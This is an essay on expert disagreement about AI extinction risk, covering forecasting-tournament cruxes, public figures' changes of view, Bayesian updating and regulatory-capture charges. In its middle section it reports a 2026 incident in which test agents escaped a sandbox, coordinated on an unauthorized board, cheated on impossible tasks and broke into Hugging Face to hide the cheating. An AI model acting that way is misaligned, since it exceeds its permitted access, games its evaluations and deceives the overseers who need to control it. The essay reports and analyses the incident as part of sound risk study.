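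At the end, the organizers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants wrote that sceptics believe that extinction would require many unprecedented things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for the danger is mostly theoretical, and that people have controlled dangerous technologies before. The sceptics gave nearly the same list. They in turn knew that the concerned group relied on rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and the commercial pressure on AI companies to be careless.

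Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. They call their evidence for this "moderate" in the summary but "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the organizers compared the lists themselves and did not ask participants whether the other group had described their views fairly. A stricter test would have been to ask judges to tell real arguments from imitated ones.

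The lists also differ in one important way. The concerned group's first argument was that *survival* would require many things to go right. The sceptics left this out when they described the concerned view, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The sceptics had learned the other side's claims about AI, but perhaps not its starting assumption that disaster will happen unless someone prevents it.

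Even so, the study is much better evidence than Field's experiment, in which sceptics read for only a few minutes. The sceptics in this study spent about two working weeks on the subject and could describe most of the case that AI is dangerous, yet their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points.

How far this applies to other people is less clear, because the organizers chose sceptics who had already spent months in the tournament and still put the risk below 1%. Anyone the arguments persuaded in 2022 would have been ineligible in 2023. Ignorance may still explain why some researchers in Field's survey were unconcerned, even though it does not explain the views of these eleven people.

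### How sure the sceptics had to be

Many participants said their forecasts were speculative and that nobody should trust them very far. Judging by their forecasts, though, the sceptics seem much more confident than that. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is some chance *w* that the concerned group is right and the risk is 20%. Even if she thinks the risk is otherwise zero, her own estimate must be at least 20% × *w*. An estimate of 0.12% therefore gives the concerned group at most a 0.6% chance of being right, or about 1 in 170.

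A sceptic may have good reasons to be almost certain that the concerned group is wrong, but that is a bold belief about eleven informed people after eight weeks of talking to them. If she gave their 20% estimate a 10% chance of being right, she would have to put the risk at 2% or more. The concerned group's estimate requires less certainty. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 40% or nearly zero will also say 20%, so a person can give that answer while thinking the sceptics may well be right.

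### Scoring a crux

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Nearly all of these questions had to be answerable by 2030. The groups and the organizers thought of about 250 and made forecasts on the few dozen most promising.

A good crux has to be informative on average. If an event would terrify a sceptic but almost certainly won't happen, waiting to see whether it happens will teach her very little. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to improve her forecast. Let *U* be an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and *C* the event in the crux question. Then

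VOI = P(*C*) × *D*(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × *D*(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*)),

where *D* measures how far a new probability *q* is from an old one *p*:

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The logarithms are to base 10. A change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more on a logarithmic scale than on an ordinary one, where a doubling of the sceptics' estimates would be too small to see.

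The study gives the example of an imaginary forecaster called Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it does not, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. The distances *D* are about 0.0080 for the rise and 0.0027 for the fall, so

VOI = 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045.

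This number means little without the best possible score for comparison. A question whose answer told Alice for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score about 0.217 for her. The question about shutdown scores about 2% of that.

That counts as a good score. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each participant's own best question was, at the median, 5.3% as informative as an oracle in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. So even someone who could choose which fact about 2030 to learn would usually remain about as uncertain as before.

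### What would change their minds

The table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. For comparison, the concerned group began at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Risk by 2100 if it does (concerned / sceptics) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can plan to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
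| Superforecasters' median estimate of the risk reaches 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in theory | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% |

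Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would pay attention if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group would if alignment researchers became less worried. The median sceptic considered the future views of alignment researchers completely uninformative. There is a reasonable explanation for this pattern, even though it looks tribal. If someone whose judgement you trust changes her mind, she has probably seen something that would convince you too. The answers therefore show whose judgement each group trusted, but they don't explain why the groups trusted such different people.

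Several subjects prominent in the public debate hardly mattered to either side. The median participant in both groups expected to learn nothing about the risk from finding out whether AI speeds up American economic growth, whether the government requires tests before companies release a model, or whether AI becomes a partisan issue. A famous mathematical proof would have changed the sceptics' views little and made the concerned group slightly less worried. By the participants' own account, the mathematical successes of 2026 should therefore have done little to settle the argument.

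The organizers asked participants how their estimate of the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said it would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that very powerful AI existed.

### The best crux and the gap it would close

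One question that stood out as likely to bring the groups together was whether METR (the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". This was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

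The middle pair shows how much it would help. The two participants, identified by the study's aliases, are Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned and at 22.9%. They disagree by 22.7 percentage points.

| | Chance of the finding | Risk if evaluators find it | Risk if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap between them | | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

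If evaluators find these abilities, Yael and Blake will disagree more, because her estimate will rise sharply and his will barely move. They will disagree less only if the evaluators find nothing and she lowers her estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's forecasts into a chance of about 22% that evaluators will find the abilities. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or a little under 22 points. The best crux that 22 people found in two months would therefore narrow the gap by about one point on average, or roughly 5%.

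A consistent forecaster cannot expect her own estimate to rise or fall on average, because if she did, she should change it now. Yael's forecasts obey this rule, and they imply that her estimate will average 22.9% after the crux is resolved. The gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than she does, and if he is right about that, she will probably end up less worried. A crux therefore brings two people's estimates closer when they disagree about whether something will happen but roughly agree about what it would mean. The groups had few disagreements of that kind about the years before 2030.

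The same rule limits how far the sceptics could expect to move. A person at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that her estimate will ever exceed 1%. The sceptics' expected changes were small partly because they started so low, and do not prove that they were closed to evidence. The median sceptic said the METR finding would multiply her estimate by ten.

The question is still open because it requires a model that can evade shutdown, and OpenAI contained the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Those agents did break out of their test and work together, which is the sort of real demonstration the sceptics had asked for in place of theory.

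Participants' predictions about how they would react also deserve some caution, because they may not have known what would change their minds. The organizers asked twice about a scenario in which AI causes two disasters by 2030, the second about ten times worse than the first. When the concerned participants had ten minutes to answer, their median answer was that this would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. When they had an hour, their median answer was that it would lower their estimate to 17%. They had also not expected new policies to change their estimates much, but several of them became less worried that spring because of the political response to GPT-4.

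### The next thousand years

Differences about the near future explained little of the disagreement, so Rosenberg and colleagues looked further ahead. Unlike some public sceptics, the sceptics in the study expected AI to surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They gave this a 90% chance, and the concerned group gave it 88%.

The organizers asked both groups when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, while three sceptics answered "never". Until then, the sceptics expected many tasks to still need people, robotics to progress slowly, and businesses to take time to adopt what laboratories invent. They also saw a 20% chance that people would build such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Their expectations resemble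 Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology.

Most of the difference disappeared when the organizers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
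| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures do not add up to 30% because each is the median of a separate set of answers.)

The two groups agree surprisingly closely that AI probably will not ruin the future but quite possibly could. The concerned group thinks nearly all of the danger falls within a lifetime, while the sceptics spread it over centuries and put very little of it before 2100. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another thought that a 1% chance of a disaster killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

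The agreement is partly due to the question, because asking about a wide range of bad outcomes over a long period will bring almost any two people's estimates closer together. The sceptics' 30% also includes outcomes from which humanity could recover, and nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. Still, the answers contradict the common view that the sceptics think AI is harmless. They also matter for policy, since a slowdown now would achieve little if the danger is centuries away.

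### Two ideas of what normally happens

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the disagreement reflects a more general difference in outlook. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about the future usually turn out wrong. The concerned group started from the history of species, in which less intelligent species, such as large mammals, often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did on most continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent.

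According to Teshi, a concerned participant in the study, sceptics reason that extinction requires events A, B, C and D, and multiply four modest probabilities to get a very small number, whereas concerned people reason that survival requires X, Y and Z, and multiply in the same way to get a small chance of survival. Carlsmith reconciled the two framings in his own estimate, but each group seems to have settled on its own.

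One reader who commented on the institute's summary suggested that worried people have to use long arguments. Anyone who predicts something unprecedented must explain in several steps why the future will differ from the past, whereas a sceptic can simply point to the past. Another reader agreed that this was probably why the arguments were long, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader added that if such an argument cannot persuade intelligent people chosen for their record of good predictions, it is probably not an exception.

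Both comments are right but incomplete. Needing a long argument does not make that argument more reliable. But precedent is a poor guide when something new is happening, so anyone who dismissed every long argument would also have dismissed most correct warnings of unprecedented events. The criticism also depends on whether superforecasters' record on elections and oil prices makes them good judges of AI.

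"Worldview" may also be a label for whatever the other explanations fail to explain. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred these general differences from what participants wrote about AI. They did not test whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. If its members trust such arguments only about AI, the difference is not general, and a less charitable explanation, such as attachment to a favourite idea, becomes more plausible.

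### Who has been right so far?

Some of the tournament's questions now have answers. By the middle of 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the results with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so more. Four questions concerned tests of AI ability:

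| What AI achieved | Probability experts had given it | Probability superforecasters had given it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

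The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold medal had been 2035, and the experts' had been 2030.

These four results are some evidence for the experts' view of AI. The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who had thought both groups equally reliable on the speed of AI should now favour the experts by nearly four to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four results would give about 65 to one, but that overstates the evidence because all four depend on the same rapid improvement in language models and so are far from independent.

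The experts had no such advantage outside AI. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual members of both groups did worse than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. The sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly was therefore a good guide to most of the questions, but not to those about AI.

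It does not follow that the superforecasters also underestimated the danger. The institute checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of existential risk, and found practically no correlation. With so few questions resolved, it could easily have missed a weak relationship, but there is no sign that better near-term forecasters lean towards either side.

Faster AI progress is also weaker evidence of danger than it seems. The sceptics of 2023 already expected AI to surpass people at most intellectual work by 2100, and said that milestones in mathematics and coding would hardly change their estimates of the risk. Their low estimates rested on beliefs about how often AI would acquire lethal goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Test scores don't measure any of these. Faster progress does weaken their argument that 2100 is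 too soon, and it leaves less time for the response they were counting on. A sceptic who relied mainly on slow progress should have raised her estimate by now, but one who relied on the difficulty of killing eight billion people has less reason to.

The results do not support the concerned group's 20% either. The closer forecasts of AI progress came from the tournament's experts, and the median AI expert among them put the risk of extinction at 3%. That is eight times the superforecasters' figure but still much nearer to it than to the concerned group's.

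Many more questions will resolve by the end of 2030, including nearly all the cruxes from 2023. Tournament participants also forecast whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in every field) exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

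## Who changed their minds, and after which events

The sceptical and worried participants in the 2023 study debated for eight weeks and barely changed their views. Several public figures have changed their minds much more within months, usually after an AI system did something they had not expected so soon. In most cases, their view of when superintelligence might arrive changed much more than their view of whether people could control it.

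### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, according to a New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he had thought such AI was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer thought so.

One reason Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind was that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he took as a sign of real understanding. He had also spent years trying to make computers learn more like brains because he assumed brains learned better, but in early 2023 he began to suspect the opposite. He told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4 had at most about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's hundred trillion, yet held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. But GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime,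 so its knowledge doesn't show that it would learn more than a person from the same text.

He already had doubts about control in the 2015 profile, where he remarked that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He makes a similar argument now.

Yoshua Bengio was already arguing in 2019 that smarter machines would find more ways to defeat the purpose of a rule, but he became more worried after ChatGPT appeared. He signed the pause letter, and in July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades. In an essay that August, he wrote that he had also been slow to worry because researchers find it psychologically hard to accept that work they are proud of might do great harm.

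An earlier expected date for superintelligence matters much more to someone who already doubts that people could stay in control of it. Suppose a researcher thinks superintelligence would have a one in five chance of ending in catastrophe. If she raises her estimate of the chance that it arrives by 2050 from 10% to 70%, her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by then rises from 2% to 14%. A colleague who makes the same revision but puts the danger at one in a thousand goes from 0.01% to 0.07%, and will see little reason for alarm.

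Yann LeCun did not change his mind in 2023 or later. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, points out that he is the only one of the three Turing Award winners who is not deeply concerned. All three understand neural networks, so expertise cannot explain the difference. LeCun doubts that language models lead to superintelligence, so he saw ChatGPT as weak evidence that superintelligence was near.

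Bill Gates watched GPT-4 pass an advanced biology exam in 2022, months before its release, and called it the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface. But in March 2023 he wrote that the problem of machines turning against people was no more urgent than before. AI Impacts' surveys suggest that the typical researcher reacted more like Gates than like Hinton. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median estimate of when human-level AI would arrive moved more than a decade earlier, while the median estimate of the risk stayed at 5%.

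### Paul Christiano in September 2026

Paul Christiano, who has worried about AI for longer than most, helped invent the technique that made ChatGPT possible, which is to train a model on people's ratings of its answers. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. That autumn he put the chance of an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around the sun, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Patel called these timelines "relatively modest" in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*.

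In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and published the statement about a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano cited the recent pace of progress and the continued difficulty of alignment. He thought AI might soon do all AI research by itself, and that six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the roughly nine years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* reports that his forecast for full automation ranged from several months to several years.

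By November he was more specific. In lectures published as Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he described a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

Christiano's 50% estimate assumes the fastest possible development, so it does not show a rise from his earlier 22%. He hopes the true chance is much lower, though he still calls it exceptionally high. His dates have changed more clearly. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of the interview, which gives a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano's earlier forecast of 15% by 2030 averaged under 3% a year.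 The two forecasts concern different abilities, but that difference could hardly account for a more than tenfold increase.

Christiano's arguments have changed much less. According to thezvi, the world Christiano describes is close to the one he might have described in 2016, apart from the timing. But Christiano also says that recent incidents with AI agents mean the risks are no longer merely theoretical, and this point concerns control as well as timing.

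### Alexandr Wang and the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. By his account, he chose the general direction, and Claude supplied more and more of the argument until it was using mathematics he had not mastered.

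The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is almost certainly correct, but mathematicians do not yet understand it and nobody has awarded the prize for it. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The next day, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. For the proof to be wrong, all these programs would need to have undiscovered bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls this as close to confirmation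 as anyone can offer for now.

In December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had still not decided whether to pay Alpöge. Its rules require publication, at least two years' wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a winner of the Fields Medal, was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. (The same article notes that Alpöge apologized for a joke about 250,000 pages of work, a figure that some newspapers had repeated as fact.)

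Two days after the announcement, Alexandr Wang of Meta published a post that began, "Superintelligence is arriving." He argued that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, so AI should soon be able to do it and improve itself. According to TheWrap, he finds it "hard to imagine" that people could control this process without constraints on it, or control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

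The proof is good evidence that AI can solve extremely hard problems when a computer can check the answer. Wang's next step is weaker, because tasks can't all be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof barely extends beyond mathematics and coding, so that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding. Wang himself lists "experimentation" among the remaining gaps, and it is a large one, since slow experiments are one of the main reasons sceptics expect progress to take time. Eliezer Yudkowsky saw the announcement as alarming and compared it to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium.

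Wang had not been a sceptic beforehand. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and former Google head Eric Schmidt in March 2025, before he joined Meta, discusses loss of control as one of the dangers. His 2026 post traces the change back to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 began solving the hardest problems in a mathematics contest for American school students and he realized that "everything is about to change", as quoted by Raj (2026) in *Superintelligence is arriving*. The Riemann announcement may have prompted him to write the post more than it changed his mind.

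Wang's view contrasts more with Meta's own position. In his July 2025 letter on personal superintelligence, reprinted in SVDaily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg was "extremely optimistic" and did not ask whether people could stay in control. If Wang is right to doubt that they could, giving everyone a superintelligence would not make them more powerful. The two men agree on the aim, since Wang also wants AI to give all humans "greater agency and empowerment".

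Wang denied any quarrel with his employer. In another post the next day, he said he was proud of what he and Zuckerberg had done to put safety first. He mentioned the months-long delay of Muse, Meta's part in the White House accord, and Zuckerberg's call for labs to spend most of their computing power on serving people. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) also quotes him as saying that leaders of other labs had already made many of the same points, and that his own point was that the path is "not inevitable". He asked the industry to leave its default path, but The Free Press Journal notes that he did not say whether Meta was on it.

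Stuart Russell overstated Meta's position when he told NDTV that the company had resisted the idea that superintelligence could lead to extinction and now accepts it. Wang wrote about losing control, which might not end in extinction, and Zuckerberg has not endorsed even that weaker claim.

### People who became less worried

Moves towards less concern have attracted less publicity, but there are some, and the reasons for them are more varied.

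Hinton became alarmed partly because of GPT-4, but the political response to it reassured three of the worried participants in the 2023 study. They had learned that more people might try to control AI, but not that it was easier to control than they had thought.

Scott Alexander lowered his estimate of the risk from about 33% in March 2023 to 20–25% that July because he had read how little the superforecasters in the tournament worried about AI. Their forecasts gave him no new information about the technology, but he respected their record. Hinton also adjusts his estimate for other people's views. He said in 2024 that he personally put the risk above 50%, but gave 10–20% after taking account of people who were less worried. Reporters quote the lower figure, which partly reflects the opinions of others, including some of his opponents.

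In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that his optimism had grown "by a big margin" over the past year. Technical work at LawZero, the nonprofit he had founded to develop his Scientist AI, had persuaded him that developers could build systems without hidden goals. This change was about whether AI can be controlled, so it bears more directly on his disagreement with LeCun than his 2023 change of mind about timing. He still warns people about the risks, since a safe design would not protect anyone if companies kept building unsafe ones.

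Bostrom, whose book had done much to spread the fear, began to worry that the public might become too afraid. In November 2023 he told the website UnHerd that excessive concern might keep people from ever developing advanced AI, which he thought would be a tragedy. He did not say that AI had become safer. He had always thought superintelligence could go extremely well, and he saw more reason to mention it once the public was frightened.

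These few people are known because reporters quote them. A famous scientist who becomes frightened makes a better story than one who calms down, so the list surely leaves out more people who became less worried. It also relies on their own explanations, and the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in a 1977 paper that people often misidentify what influenced their judgements and give a plausible reason instead. Someone whose opinion has drifted for years may sincerely remember changing their mind on one striking day. Hinton's and Bengio's accounts are more believable because their earlier views are on record, but those records confirm only which of their views changed, not why.

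### The Hugging Face break-in and its two readings

Changes of mind are hard to trace, so it helps to compare how different people responded to the same event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and copied private code. They had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board.

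Bengio called the OpenAI-linked agent data breach a "wake-up call". According to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'*, he said that agents had been cheating and deceiving in controlled tests for months, and that this was the same behaviour in the real world. Christiano and Wiblin go further, saying the episode unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. They say the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are very large differences, because sceptics mainly doubt that AI would develop such aims.

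LeCun told Fortune that the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents "totally preventable". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible. LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about extinction. Forlini applies LeCun's phrase "zero concerns" to the recent incidents, although the headline applies it to extinction.

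The published investigations largely support LeCun about the containment. According to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that it had known since late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and that early signals could have prompted a faster response. OpenAI had also switched off the usual safeguards to see how far the agents could go. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, cites a New York Times report that two employees had told executives they were worried about poor monitoring during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible.

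His claim that the agents did exactly what OpenAI asked is harder to defend. OpenAI had set them hacking tasks, but nobody told them to attack another company. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* explains that between 30% and 40% of the tasks were impossible as set, and that the agents found a way to cheat. They acted as though a scorer would read their reasoning and mark them down for cheating. There was no scorer reading it, and their answers would have received full marks. They broke into Hugging Face to find out how the imaginary scorer worked and to hide the cheating. A minority of the agents refused to take part and described the attack as unethical and outside their task.

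Social Europe calls this "obedience, not rebellion", because the agents had no goal beyond the one they were given. That is fair but not very reassuring, since Russell's coffee robot is also obedient and the fear never depended on machines rebelling. The investigations do not show that the agents tried to gain power for its own sake, or that they could withstand OpenAI once its staff understood what was going on.

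Even these findings have limits. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation, restricted it to the week of the attack and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. The investigators also used AI models to help analyse the records, and METR's chief scientist said those models accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily. OpenAI's report on its own conduct covers the full two months, but in less depth.

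The two readings are more compatible than they sound, because people can blame a company for failing to contain its AI agents and still have reason to be careful about the agents. OpenAI accepted both readings, promising better containment and calling the breach a "warning shot" (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). In *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects to a viral summary that described the agents as "secret AI civilizations". He insists that the agents did what they were programmed to do, yet he calls the affair the nightmare he had been warning about for three years.

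Which reading people choose affects what they want done. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argues that blaming the agent makes alignment research look like the main remedy, whereas blaming the company points to compulsory testing, incident reporting and legal liability. A government could ask for all of these.

LeCun and Bengio disagree mainly about whether good containment would keep working as AI improves. Olson, in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face shows AI is getting too hard*, observes that a sandbox is itself software, with bugs like any other, and that models are getting better at finding bugs. If she is right, containment that fails today because of carelessness could later fail even when developers take every precaution. The July incident cannot settle the question, because OpenAI was not careful enough for it to be a fair test.

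### Why the same event moves some people and not others

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how reasonable people could react so differently. Write the starting probability as odds, so that 1% becomes 1 to 99. Then multiply:

new odds = old odds × P(event | AI is dangerous) / P(event | AI is not dangerous).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a break-in like this one is three times as likely in a world where advanced AI is dangerous as in one where it isn't. A person who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which become 3 to 99, or about 3%. A person who starts at 30% has odds of 3 to 7, which become 9 to 7, or about 56%. If the break-in is equally likely in both worlds, the ratio is 1 and neither person should change their estimate.

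| Starting estimate | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 23% |
| 30% | 30% | 56% | 93% |

With a ratio of 3, the person who starts at 1% moves to about 3%, and the person who starts at 30% moves to about 56%. Both have responded correctly to the same information, but the gap between them has grown from 29 percentage points to about 53. The first person can truthfully say that the event tripled her estimate, and the second will still think her estimate has hardly changed.

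LeCun's explanation implies a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a leaky sandbox would let agents out whether or not AI is dangerous in the long run. Bengio evidently thinks the ratio is well above 1. They could make some progress by considering particular features of the incident. Careless engineering explains very well why the agents reached the internet, but less well why they tried to hide their cheating. Even if LeCun accepted a ratio of 3, he would have little reason to change his public position, because his estimate would rise only from 0.01% to 0.03%. He would need evidence with a ratio of about 1,100 to move from 0.01% to Hinton's 10%.

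The rule also suggests why sudden conversions tend to be towards alarm. Suppose that in any given year a serious incident has a 30% chance of happening if AI is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is not. An incident then has a ratio of 3 and raises a person's estimate that AI is dangerous from 30% to 56% in a day. A year without one has a ratio of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and lowers the same estimate from 30% to 25%. After four quiet years the estimate would be about 14%, but the person would have changed his mind gradually rather than on a particular day.

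## Whether money and ideology explain the positions

People who start from different estimates of the danger can respond very differently to the same event, but that does not explain why their starting estimates differ. Many people in the dispute say their opponents believe whatever makes them money. Geoffrey Hinton told NDTV that Jensen Huang has a large financial interest in fast progress because "obviously, he wants to sell more chips". Other critics make a similar charge against Dario Amodei, who warns about AI while his company sells it.

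### The charges

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's chief adviser on AI until March 2026, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture here means that large firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors.

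Capture can happen even when the same rule applies to everyone. If every AI developer had to spend $10 million a year on safety tests, a startup with annual revenue of $50 million would spend a fifth of it on them. The rule would barely affect Anthropic, which analysts expected to take in $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to IBTimes UK's *'Godfather of AI' Says xAI Can't Compete with OpenAI and Anthropic*.

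Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, when he said Amodei and Demis Hassabis were behind a plan for a federal body to test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that China would win while American models waited in line (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026).

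Yann LeCun thinks companies like Anthropic exaggerate AI's dangers to suppress open-weight models. In November 2025 Anthropic described a large cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher regulation. LeCun replied that such companies were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open-source competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. A year later he wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" ever since GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 while Amodei worked there. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports that he compared this to an Ottoman ban on printing.

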